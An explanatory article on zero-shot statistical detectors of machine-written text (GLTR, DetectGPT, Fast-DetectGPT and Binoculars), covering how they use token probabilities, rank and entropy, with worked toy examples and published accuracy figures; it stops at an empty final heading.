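# Zero-shot statistical detectors of machine-written text: GLTR, DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

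## How word probabilities can reveal machine text, and how GLTR displayed them

Zero-shot statistical detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text's words to estimate whether a machine wrote it. Most other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Zero-shot detectors skip that training, though someone still has to choose a threshold, the score past which a text counts as machine-written. Four well-known examples are GLTR (2019), DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT (both 2023) and Binoculars (2024). All four rely on the tendency of the usual text-generation methods to favour words that a language model rates as probable, whereas people choose less probable words more often.

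### How a language model writes

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and there are tens of thousands of candidates. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. A program writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

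The most obvious way to pick each token is to draw it with exactly the probability the model gives it, which is called pure sampling. This works badly with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail the text. One of their samples, supposedly about stranded whales, contains the invented word "umidauda". When they always took the single most probable token instead, about 74% of the passages got stuck in a repeating loop.

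Practical systems therefore use something in between, controlled mainly by three settings. Temperature (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when one continuation dominates than when many are plausible.

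Suppose a model has only four tokens to choose from, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first to about 73% and cuts each of the last two to under 5%. Top-k with k = 2 removes the last two, and so does top-p with p = 0.75. A person could still write either of them. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that typical truncation settings would rule out 8 to 18% of the tokens that human writers chose.

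### Measuring surprise

The probability of a whole text is a minute number, so detectors work with logarithms. A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability, and a text's log probability is the sum over its tokens. Flip the sign, divide by the number of tokens N, and the result is the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

High values mean that the model gave the text a low probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/8 has 3.

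The same list of predictions gives two more quantities. A token's rank is its place in the list, ordered from most to least probable. Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token, calculated by averaging the surprise of every candidate, weighted by its probability.

Take the four-token model again and let it give the same probabilities at each of four positions (a real model's probabilities change at every step). The entropy is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits throughout. Now compare two texts, M and H:

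| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, token probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
| M, surprise in bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| H, token probability | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| H, surprise in bits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |

M is the more machine-like of the two. It sits half a bit below the entropy, and H sits half a bit above it.

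But the toy model also shows that low log-perplexity comes from the rule used to pick words, so machine text need not have it. Pure sampling from this model would produce texts that average exactly 1.75 bits, because entropy is the expected surprise. Top-k sampling with k = 2 lowers the average to 1.33 bits, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.36.

Real models behave the same way. Published figures usually give perplexity, which is 2 raised to the log-perplexity in bits, so a perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to about 3.6 bits per token. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity on passages from GPT-2 Large in 2019. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) did so for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with prompts matched to 2,000 human texts.

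| Text | GPT-2 Large (Holtzman and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B (Dubois and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 6.88 (k = 40) | 6.38 (k = 20) |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 11.07 |
| Human | 12.38 | 14.32 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 19.07 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 38.08 |

Human writing lies in the middle of both columns. Tight settings give text that is too predictable, pure sampling gives text that is too strange, and a well-chosen top-p comes close to the human figure. (The Llama numbers are a bit noisy. At k = 50 the perplexity is 16.04, well above its neighbours at k = 20 and k = 75, perhaps because a few odd texts dominate the average.)

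It is less clear why people do not write the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language use itself, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, training a larger model in the same way will not close the gap.

### What a detector can read, and how researchers grade it

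The source model is the language model that may have written the text, and the scoring model is the one whose probabilities the detector uses. In the white-box setting, the detector has access to the source model's probabilities for the text, though not necessarily its weights, so the source model can also be the scoring model. In the black-box setting, the detector lacks those probabilities and has to rely on other models. A scoring model that replaces an unknown or closed source model is called a surrogate.

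Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Changing the threshold to flag more machine texts usually flags more human texts too. Most papers on zero-shot detectors report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

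A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless. For example, a detector might rate five out of 100 human texts as more machine-like than all 100 machine texts in a test, and the other 95 as less machine-like than any of them. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but any threshold that catches even one machine text would also flag five human texts. For anyone who marks student essays, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is therefore a more useful measure.

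AUROC falls below 0.5 when a detector tends to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. Dubois and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 for Binoculars on Llama text sampled at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.02 on text from the same model at 1.1. At the higher temperature, sampling no longer favours probable words, and the output looks more surprising than human writing.

### Before GLTR, and beside it

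*Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring* (Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon, 2008) used the same calculation but applied the opposite rule. It flagged texts with high perplexity as fake, so it would have flagged H. The paper aimed to detect web spam, such as pages stuffed with keywords or text from Markov generators, which choose each word based on only the few words before it. Such text has high perplexity because these generators produce sequences that no person would write.

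It worked only on crude fakes. On test texts of 5,000 words, their scoring model, built from four-word sequences in Wikipedia, had an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 against a generator that looked back one word, but 0.38 against one that looked back two. Their remedy was a score based on relative entropy, which penalises a text for missing a word that was almost certain to come next. For example, "breakfast" is almost certain after "bed and", so "bed and the" is a sign of forgery. The new score raised the F-measure against the second generator from 0.38 to 0.92. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, found low entropy in generated text, whereas the earlier work had found high entropy. They attributed the reversal to better language models.

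OpenAI tested a simple zero-shot detector in the same year as GLTR. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) set a threshold on a text's "total probability" under the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. *STADEE* (2023) describes the method as a threshold on average log probability; the two measures rank texts of equal length identically. The detector was 83 to 85% accurate on top-k 40 output, where guessing gives 50%. A logistic regression trained on counts of words and word pairs, a very simple classifier, got 93% or more on top-k 40 text. When the researchers fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept scoring with the original model, the zero-shot method's accuracy fell to 76%.

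### What GLTR shows

GLTR, short for Giant Language model Test Room and pronounced "glitter", was developed at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. It colours the words of a text and leaves the reader to judge whether a machine wrote it. In Harvard SEAS's *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, Strobelt explained that machine text used to be recognisable by its mistakes, and that the sign was now "highly probable (and somewhat boring) words".

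GLTR computes three values for each word, which Gehrmann and colleagues call tests. Test 1 is the probability the scoring model gave the word. Test 2 is the word's rank among the model's predictions. Test 3 is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. The first two check whether the word came from the top of the list. The third checks whether the preceding words are so familiar that the model's next prediction is overly confident.

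The main display colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions. By default, words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. (Every token of both texts in the toy example would be green, since the bands are only informative with a full-sized vocabulary.) A second overlay shows each word's probability as a fraction of the probability of the model's first choice. Three histograms above the text summarise the colours, these fractions and the entropies, and hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions for that position.

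GLTR gets its probabilities from two models, GPT-2 117M and BERT. GPT-2 117M, the smallest GPT-2, predicts each word from the words before it. BERT, Google's model, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. To score a text with BERT, GLTR hides one word at a time and gives the model 30 words of context in each direction.

GLTR's main example was a then-famous GPT-2 story about a herd of unicorns that spoke perfect English. In GLTR, the generated part of the story has no purple words and hardly any red ones, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract have plenty of both. The larger GPT-2 that wrote the story was not public at the time, so GLTR used a closely related model as a surrogate. Strobelt and Gehrmann write on the tool's web page that the informative parts of a text almost always appear in red or purple, because surprising terms convey the message.

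### How well the features separate texts

To measure how well the tests worked, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 texts from each of three machine and three human sources. The machine sources were GPT-2 1.5B at temperature 0.7, the same model with top-k 40, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for automatic sports and election reports. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. They trained a logistic regression on four sources at a time, two human and two machine, and tested it on the other two.

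| Feature | AUC |
|---|---|
| Rank bands, GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Rank bands, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |
| Average probability, GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Average probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Bag of words (which words occur, ignoring order) | 0.63 ± 0.11 |

The rank bands clearly outperform average probability, even under BERT, which wrote none of the texts. Results for average probability vary so widely that one spread below the GPT-2 mean is 0.46, worse than guessing. Average probability may do worse partly because a word with one chance in a thousand and a word with one in a million both add almost nothing to the average, whereas the bands count rare words directly. Rare words are more common in the human texts, which used words from outside the top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the machine texts did under GPT-2, and 1.67 times as often under BERT. People also used low-ranked words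 where the entropy was low, that is, where the model gave most of the probability to other words.

The table has no row for entropy, and papers disagree on whether entropy is higher or lower in machine text. *DetectLLM* (2023) lists it as a baseline on the idea that it is higher, the reverse of the pattern in GLTR.

These AUCs come from a small classifier trained on GLTR's features, not from a zero-shot detector, and GLTR's browser tool did not include that classifier. The test was also small, with 300 articles, and rather easy, because two of the three machine sources were the same model with settings that favour probable words. The researchers tried to pick human texts published near or after GPT-2's release, so that the model would not have trained on them, but the children's books came from a 2015 corpus.

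### The student study

Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether the colours help readers, using 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the overlay and then five with it, and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. Each set contained two GPT-2 texts, one Heliograf text and two *New York Times* texts. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the overlay to 72.3% with it, and the 18.1-point gain remained after controls for native language and for how hard the students found the task.

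The gain is probably real, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much of it the colours caused. Students always saw the overlay in the second round, after they had practised on five texts and had a short tutorial with an example of human and machine text side by side. A control group that got the tutorial and a second round without colours would have isolated the effect of the colours. The researchers assigned texts to rounds at random, so easier texts in the second round don't explain the gain.

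The students' accuracy without help was also low. Three of every five texts were machine-made, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, better than the class did. The students judged 56% of the texts to be real, when only 40% were. They mistook Heliograf's texts for real ones more often than GPT-2's (68.6% against 51.4%). Each round produced 175 judgements, five from each of 35 students, all of whom knew something about language models.

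The 72% figure can't be assumed to hold for present-day text. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) called it highly probable that untrained readers using this kind of highlighting would do substantially worse on text from newer models, but did not test this. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) gives a small illustration. In GLTR's colours, a text written wholly by ChatGPT stood out from a human one, but a human text that ChatGPT had only polished did not, because its share of top-ranked words was close to the human level.

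### The assumption underneath

GLTR relies on generators oversampling probable words. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expected someone to try to evade detection by deliberately sampling from the tail. They argued that this would make the text less coherent, so a reader might still notice what GLTR's colours missed. That seems right for crude tampering. But given the perplexity figures above, the argument is weaker than it was in 2019, because top-p sampling produces coherent text with predictability close to that of human writing.

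The researchers' other caveat has become the more serious one. Generated text often continues or answers a prompt that the detector doesn't have. Without the prompt, even a detector with full access to the source model can rate words as improbable when they were nearly certain given the prompt. The researchers' informal checks suggested that the influence of GPT-2's opening text faded quickly, and they asked for a proper study. GPT-2 was continuing a passage, but a chat assistant follows an instruction that can shape every sentence of the reply. Binoculars was built partly to deal with that problem.

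## DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT: comparing a text with alternatives to it

A plain threshold on log probability can misclassify texts because some are predictable whoever writes them. A person's routine football report can easily be more predictable to a language model than a machine's poem. DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT address this by comparing each text with alternatives to it. DetectGPT rewords the passage about 100 times, while Fast-DetectGPT compares the token at each position with others that could have appeared there.

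### How DetectGPT works

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is based on the hypothesis that small changes to a machine-written text should usually lower its log probability under the model that wrote it, while changes to a human text may lower or raise it and should roughly cancel out on average. This is plausible because a model selects words partly by their probability, so most replacements will be less probable, whereas a person chooses words without reference to the model.

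The detector turns this into a score in four steps:

1. Hide random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and let T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps, write replacements. The result is a perturbation, a slightly reworded copy. Make about 100 of them.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every copy under the scoring model.
3. Subtract the copies' mean log probability from the original's.
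4. Divide by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities, and flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there are only four copies. The original has a log probability of −210, and the copies have −222, −218, −226 and −222. Their mean is −222, so the original is 12 above it. The standard deviation is about 3.3, which gives a score of about 3.7. Another text has a log probability of −260, and its copies have −258, −264, −262 and −256. Their mean is also −260, so this text scores 0 and looks human. Adding 100 to all five numbers would not change the score, because it depends only on how the text compares with its copies.

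Dividing by the standard deviation typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC. (The printed algorithm divides by the square root of the standard deviation, but this is apparently a mistake, since the paper's text specifies the standard deviation itself.) The quality of the copies matters more. Detection was poor when Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random tokens, presumably because random words make any text less probable. Larger versions of T5 gave better results, and accuracy kept improving up to about 100 copies. *DetectLLM* describes a variant that uses the logarithms of the tokens' ranks and reaches the same accuracy with fewer copies.

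### What "curvature" means here

Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of curvature. Each text is a point in an imagined landscape where neighbouring points have similar meanings and height is log probability. If a machine text sits near a hilltop, a step in almost any direction leads down.

In calculus, the Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives, which describe how the function bends. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the bending along every axis and is negative at a rounded hilltop. Hutchinson's estimator obtains the trace from random steps. If the entries of a step z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then the average of zᵀHz equals the trace of H. Looking one step forward and one step back approximates each of these terms:

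zᵀHz ≈ f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x)

Here f is the log probability. If z and −z are equally likely, f(x + z) and f(x − z) have the same average, and the formula simplifies to

−½ × trace(H) ≈ f(x) − average of f(x + z)

The right-hand side is DetectGPT's score before the division, with T5's rewordings as the steps.

This derivation is only approximate. Text consists of separate tokens and has no derivatives, so the argument assumes a continuous space of meanings behind it. The paper also assumes, without proof, that T5's edits act like independent, symmetric steps in that space. The formula is accurate only for small steps, and changing 15% of the words is a large one. The detector needs only a weaker property, local optimality, which is how much more probable a text is under the model than slightly edited versions of it. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text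 Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is technically what the score estimates.

### How accurate DetectGPT was

The main test covered five source models, from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, each scoring its own output. The human texts were news articles (the XSum dataset), Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) and stories from Reddit (WritingPrompts). Mitchell and colleagues gave each model the first 30 tokens of a human text and let it write the rest. They used 500 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

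| Average AUROC over five models | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Log probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy (high means machine) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

DetectGPT improves on the simpler scores by a lot on news but by almost nothing on stories, where those scores already do well. The Wikipedia result is an average across models, and DetectGPT's AUROC falls steeply as they get larger, from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.90 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. Log-rank, which uses no rewordings, also falls, from 0.94 to 0.76, so the rewordings are probably not the only cause of the decline.

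Mitchell and colleagues also compared DetectGPT with OpenAI's trained detectors, RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on millions of GPT-2 samples. The classifiers matched or beat DetectGPT on English news. They did worse on answers to biomedical questions (PubMedQA), where DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.84 on GPT-3 text and the larger classifier had 0.71. On German news the classifiers failed altogether, while DetectGPT did about as well as on English. This is not very surprising, since the classifiers were trained on English, and DetectGPT also needed one change for German, a multilingual version of T5.

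### Fast-DetectGPT: one pass instead of a hundred copies

DetectGPT is slow because changing a word changes the context for every word after it, so the scoring model has to process each copy afresh after T5 has written it. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the original text as the context and, at each position, compares the actual token with others that a model might have put there. A single pass over the text produces the predictions for every position, so the alternatives need no further runs.

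The score is

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log probability to be expected from the alternatives and σ is its standard deviation. Let p(v) be the scoring model's probability for token v at a given position, and q(v) the probability under the sampling model, which proposes the alternatives. Each position then contributes:

- to μ: the sum over all tokens v of q(v) × log p(v)
- to σ²: the sum over all tokens v of q(v) × (log p(v))², minus the square of that position's contribution to μ

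The default version estimates these values by drawing 10,000 alternatives. The exact sums give almost identical accuracy and take about 10% less time.

One model can play both roles, in which case −μ is the entropy summed over all positions. The numerator is then the log probability plus this entropy, which is how far the text's total surprisal falls below its expected value under the model.

The toy texts M and H from the previous section show the arithmetic. M has a log probability of −5 bits and the expected value is −7, so the numerator is +2. Each position adds ½×1² + ¼×2² + ¼×3² − 1.75² = 0.6875 to the variance, so the total over four positions is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 1.66. M therefore scores +1.21. H, with a log probability of −9 bits, scores −1.21.

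If both texts grow to 100 tokens with the same mix, the numerator grows 25-fold but the standard deviation only fivefold, so the scores become +6.03 and −6.03. This is why longer texts are easier to classify. On GPT-4 stories, Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy rose steadily with length, while DetectGPT's fell beyond 90 words. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that such declines might occur because T5 fills gaps less reliably when there are more than about 20 at once.

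### Why entropy works as a baseline

Entropy alone is barely better than chance in the white-box tests, with an average AUROC of 0.5048. On ChatGPT text scored by GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, it falls to 0.2658. This is below chance only because the rule treats high entropy as a sign of machine writing, and reversing the rule would give 0.73. Whether machine text has higher or lower entropy than human text depends on the generator, which may be why papers disagree about it.

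As a baseline, entropy adjusts for how predictable the next token is in each context. Nearly everyone would continue "the United States of" with "America", so the low surprise of that token is no evidence of who wrote it. After "she opened the", some surprise is normal. Adding the entropy to the log probability removes much of this variation between contexts. On ChatGPT news articles, Bao and colleagues found that it reduced the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63.

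### Speed, accuracy and the "75%"

DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, about 22 hours, to score news texts from five models on one A100 graphics processor. Fast-DetectGPT was about 340 times as fast, taking 233 seconds. It was also more accurate, with an average white-box AUROC of 0.9887, compared with 0.9554 for DetectGPT.

Bao and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 75%. The calculation is valid, but the figure is easy to misread because it measures how much of the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1.0 was closed. DetectGPT was 0.0446 short of 1.0, and the AUROC rose by 0.033, which is about 75% of that gap.

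Fast-DetectGPT's lead over DetectGPT also depends on the test. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, ran a harder white-box comparison in which models continued 120 tokens of human writing for up to 200 more. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.80 on news and DetectGPT averaged 0.78. The gap was about 0.09 on Wikipedia text and stories.

The original white-box results are odd. Mitchell and colleagues describe their machine texts as pure samples at temperature 1. Holtzman and colleagues found that models assign such text lower probability than human writing, so plain log probability should have an AUROC below 0.5, but it reaches 0.83 on news. Switching to top-k 40 raises it only to 0.87. Bao and colleagues report typical Fast-DetectGPT scores of about 3 for machine text and 0 for human text, which are also too high for pure sampling with a single model. Zhou and colleagues show that, under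 such sampling, the scores of long machine texts should centre on 0, and human texts would have to fall below that. A truncation setting left on in the generation software would explain these results. This is a guess, but if it is right, the tests were easier than they looked. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) treats the higher scores of machine text as an empirical tendency.

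### What happens without the source model

DetectGPT needs only the total log probability of each text, which GPT-3's paid interface supplied but ChatGPT's did not. Fast-DetectGPT needs the probability of every possible token at each position, which commercial services rarely provide. For most commercial models, a detector therefore has to use a surrogate model.

Bao and colleagues measured the cost of this with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the surrogate. (Fast-DetectGPT also used GPT-J as its sampling model.)

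| Source of the machine text | Scoring model | Log probability | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | The source model | 0.8683 | 0.9554 | 0.9887 |
| Five open models | GPT-Neo-2.7B | – | 0.8736 | 0.9677 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.9364 | 0.8223 | 0.9615 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.8212 | 0.6228 | 0.9061 |

The averages in the second row are slightly inflated because GPT-Neo-2.7B is one of the five source models. Without it, the averages are 0.847 for DetectGPT and 0.960 for Fast-DetectGPT. On GPT-4 text, DetectGPT does much worse than the plain log probability it was meant to improve on. This may be because the difference between the probabilities a model assigns to two similar wordings is too specific to that model for a surrogate to reproduce, while a surrogate can better approximate how predictable the text is overall.

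Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%. That is a strong result for a surrogate model, but the test had only 150 human stories, so the 1% threshold depended on the scores of one or two of them. Catching 89% of GPT-4's stories required a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

DetectGPT can also perform poorly when it has access to the source model. When Llama-13B scored its own Wikipedia-style text, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.5204, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.8717 on the same text, and 0.8028 with the surrogate.

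### Choosing a surrogate

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran DetectGPT's test with 23 scoring models on text from 15 source models, and found that small scoring models were better than large ones at detecting text from large, modern source models. On ChatGPT text, the tiny OPT-125M had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.58 for OPT-6.7B from the same family and 0.45 for GPT-J. They also tried partly trained versions of another family, Pythia, and the fully trained version was consistently the worst. They suggest that large models fit human writing closely and give high scores only to machine text from models of their own size or larger, while small models give high scores to a wider range of machine text.

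Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, dispute that size is the problem. Some commercial interfaces return the probability of each token in a submitted text, along with those of the few most probable tokens at each position. Glimpse estimates the remaining probabilities from these, which is enough to compute Fast-DetectGPT's score. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, the average AUROC on text from five commercial models was about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for GPT-Neo-2.7B. Newer open models did worse than either, averaging 0.79 for Llama3-8B, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Phi-2. Phi-2 is the same size as GPT-Neo-2.7B, so size alone can't explain the difference. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because GPT-Neo-2.7B was again paired with GPT-J, while the other open models were used alone.

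Nobody has a reliable rule for picking a surrogate, and recent work tries to correct for a poor match. *kNNProxy* (2026) adjusts a surrogate's predictions to resemble those of the unknown source model. *FIBER* (2026) keeps Fast-DetectGPT's score as its main signal but combines it with evidence from other detectors.

A bad match can remove most of the advantage. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) used the small Qwen3.5-2B to score text that five recent models had written in response to instructions. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.588, while log probability alone reached 0.772 and entropy alone 0.812. For one source model they examined more closely, instructions lowered the expected surprise at each position but left the actual surprise about the same. Fast-DetectGPT's score depends on the difference between the two, so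 it shrank towards the human level. Low entropy had become a useful sign of machine writing, but subtracting the expected surprise removed that signal from the score.

The ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts in the table above also came from instructions, so instructions alone don't explain the collapse. The surrogate made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues gave the detectors access to the source model, methods of this type were again the most accurate. Zhou and colleagues used a pair of 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models as surrogates and measured average AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT of 0.957 on GPT-4o text and 0.944 on Claude 3.5 Haiku text. But their source models were continuing human passages, which made the text easier to detect.

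## Binoculars: measuring surprise against what a second model expects

Binoculars, like Fast-DetectGPT, compares how surprising a text is with the surprise expected from a model's predictions. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues designed it to handle text written in response to a prompt the detector doesn't have (*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, 2024). They reported that it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. The detection rate is impressive, but their test sets were too small to establish a false positive rate that low.

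### The capybara problem

Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. It wrote about "Dr. Capy Cosmos", who studies black holes and whose large, round eyes peer through telescopes. These words are predictable to anyone who knows the request, but a detector that has only the reply gives them a low probability.

The Falcon language model gave the paragraph a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both the human and the machine texts in the study. A detector that relied on low surprise would therefore have called it human. DetectGPT also misclassified it, with a score of 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the chance of machine authorship at 49.71%. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Low surprise can also mislead, since the prompt "1, 2, 3," leads to "4, 5, 6", which is predictable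 whether a person or a machine writes it.

Their remedy is to estimate how surprising a language model's own choices would be in the same contexts. A strange subject makes the next word harder to predict, so the expected surprise should rise along with the actual surprise. For the capybara paragraph, the expected surprise was about 3.0. The actual surprise, 2.20, is low by comparison, and Binoculars correctly flagged the text.

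### How the score works

Binoculars runs two models over the text. By default these are Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct. This is the actual surprise.
2. At each position, take every token that could come next and work out how much it would surprise Falcon-7B-Instruct. Average these values, weighted by the probabilities that Falcon-7B gives to the tokens, and then average over all positions. This is the log cross-perplexity, or the expected surprise.
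3. Divide the first number by the second.

As a formula, with q for Falcon-7B's probabilities and p for Falcon-7B-Instruct's:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ over positions Σ over tokens v of q(v) × log p(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

(The paper's printed formula has the two models the other way round in the denominator, but its explanation and its default settings match the version here.)

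Low scores indicate machine-written text. The standard threshold is 0.901, so Binoculars flags a text whose surprise is about 10% or more below the expected level. Human texts average about 1. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels in the division.

The two models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Step 2 matches each token's probability under one model with the same token's surprise under the other, which is impossible if the models use different lists of tokens. This is one reason to pair a model with its own instruction-tuned version.

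Suppose we add a second model to the toy example, and it gives the four tokens probabilities of 3/8, 1/4, 3/16 and 3/16, while the first model keeps its 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The expected surprise is 3/8×1 + 1/4×2 + 3/16×3 + 3/16×3 = 2.0 bits per token. The last row of the table adds a text with the same surprise as H, but from a context where the expected surprise is 3.0 bits.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict at 0.901 |
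|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.625 | Machine |
| H | 2.25 | 2.0 | 1.125 | Human |
| Odd subject | 2.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | Machine |

No threshold on log-perplexity alone could separate H from the last text.

As with Fast-DetectGPT, a single model could fill both roles. Hans and colleagues tested this on student essays generated by ChatGPT. The AUROC was 0.988 with Falcon-7B alone and 0.795 with Falcon-7B-Instruct alone, compared with 0.998 for the pair. On news, all three versions scored above 0.99. So most of the benefit comes from dividing by an expected value, if the model supplying it is suitable. Adding a second model improves the results further, and they found that the method works best when the two models are very close in ability.

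### Does it solve the problem it was built for?

The denominator only partly corrects for the missing prompt, because it is also calculated without the prompt. It reflects the prompt's influence only through the preceding words, so the first unexpected "capybara" still counts as a surprise.

A hidden instruction can also lower the expected surprise, as Wang and colleagues found in instructed text from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. This weakens Binoculars by raising its ratio towards the human level, and it weakens Fast-DetectGPT too.

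Wang and colleagues traced the fall by splitting the log cross-perplexity into the entropy of the model that supplies the weights and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' predictions differ (1.94 and 0.06 bits in the toy example). The fall came mainly from lower entropy on Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and answers to everyday questions, but mainly from closer agreement between the models on CNN and Daily Mail news. The capybara paragraph therefore fairly illustrates how the method can work, but instructed text in general does not behave like it.

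### The link with Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars look quite different in their papers, yet they are built from the same two quantities. Write S for the log-perplexity, C for the log cross-perplexity and N for the number of tokens. If Fast-DetectGPT uses Falcon-7B as its sampling model and Falcon-7B-Instruct as its scoring model, then the text's log probability is −N × S and the value expected from the alternatives is −N × C. The scores become

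Fast-DetectGPT = N × (C − S) / σ

Binoculars = S / C

where σ is the standard deviation of the alternatives' log probability. Bao and colleagues themselves note that their expected value is a cross-entropy between two models. A Fast-DetectGPT score of 0 corresponds exactly to a Binoculars score of 1, since both occur when a text is as surprising as expected. With the second toy model as the sampling model, σ is 1.73, so M scores +1.73 and H scores −0.58.

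The two methods can still rank texts differently. If one text has 0.8 bits of surprise where 1.0 is expected, and another has 3.4 bits where 4.0 are expected, the ratios are 0.80 and 0.85, so Binoculars rates the first as more machine-like. The differences are 0.2 and 0.6 bits, so Fast-DetectGPT rates the second as more machine-like, unless dividing by σ reverses the order. In practice σ seems to matter little, as Wang and colleagues found that leaving it out had a negligible effect on Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy.

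A longer text with the same mix of tokens gets a more extreme Fast-DetectGPT score but the same Binoculars score. A fixed Binoculars threshold therefore means the same thing for a paragraph and an essay, although a paragraph's score is noisier. Hans and colleagues found that detection improved as they lengthened the texts from 128 to 512 tokens.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that Binoculars handles improbable words better because it computes the cross-entropy exactly, while Fast-DetectGPT estimates it from samples. This is doubtful because Bao and colleagues got almost identical accuracy from sampling and from exact sums. When the two detectors give different results, the choice of models is a more likely reason than the formula.

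### The 90% claim

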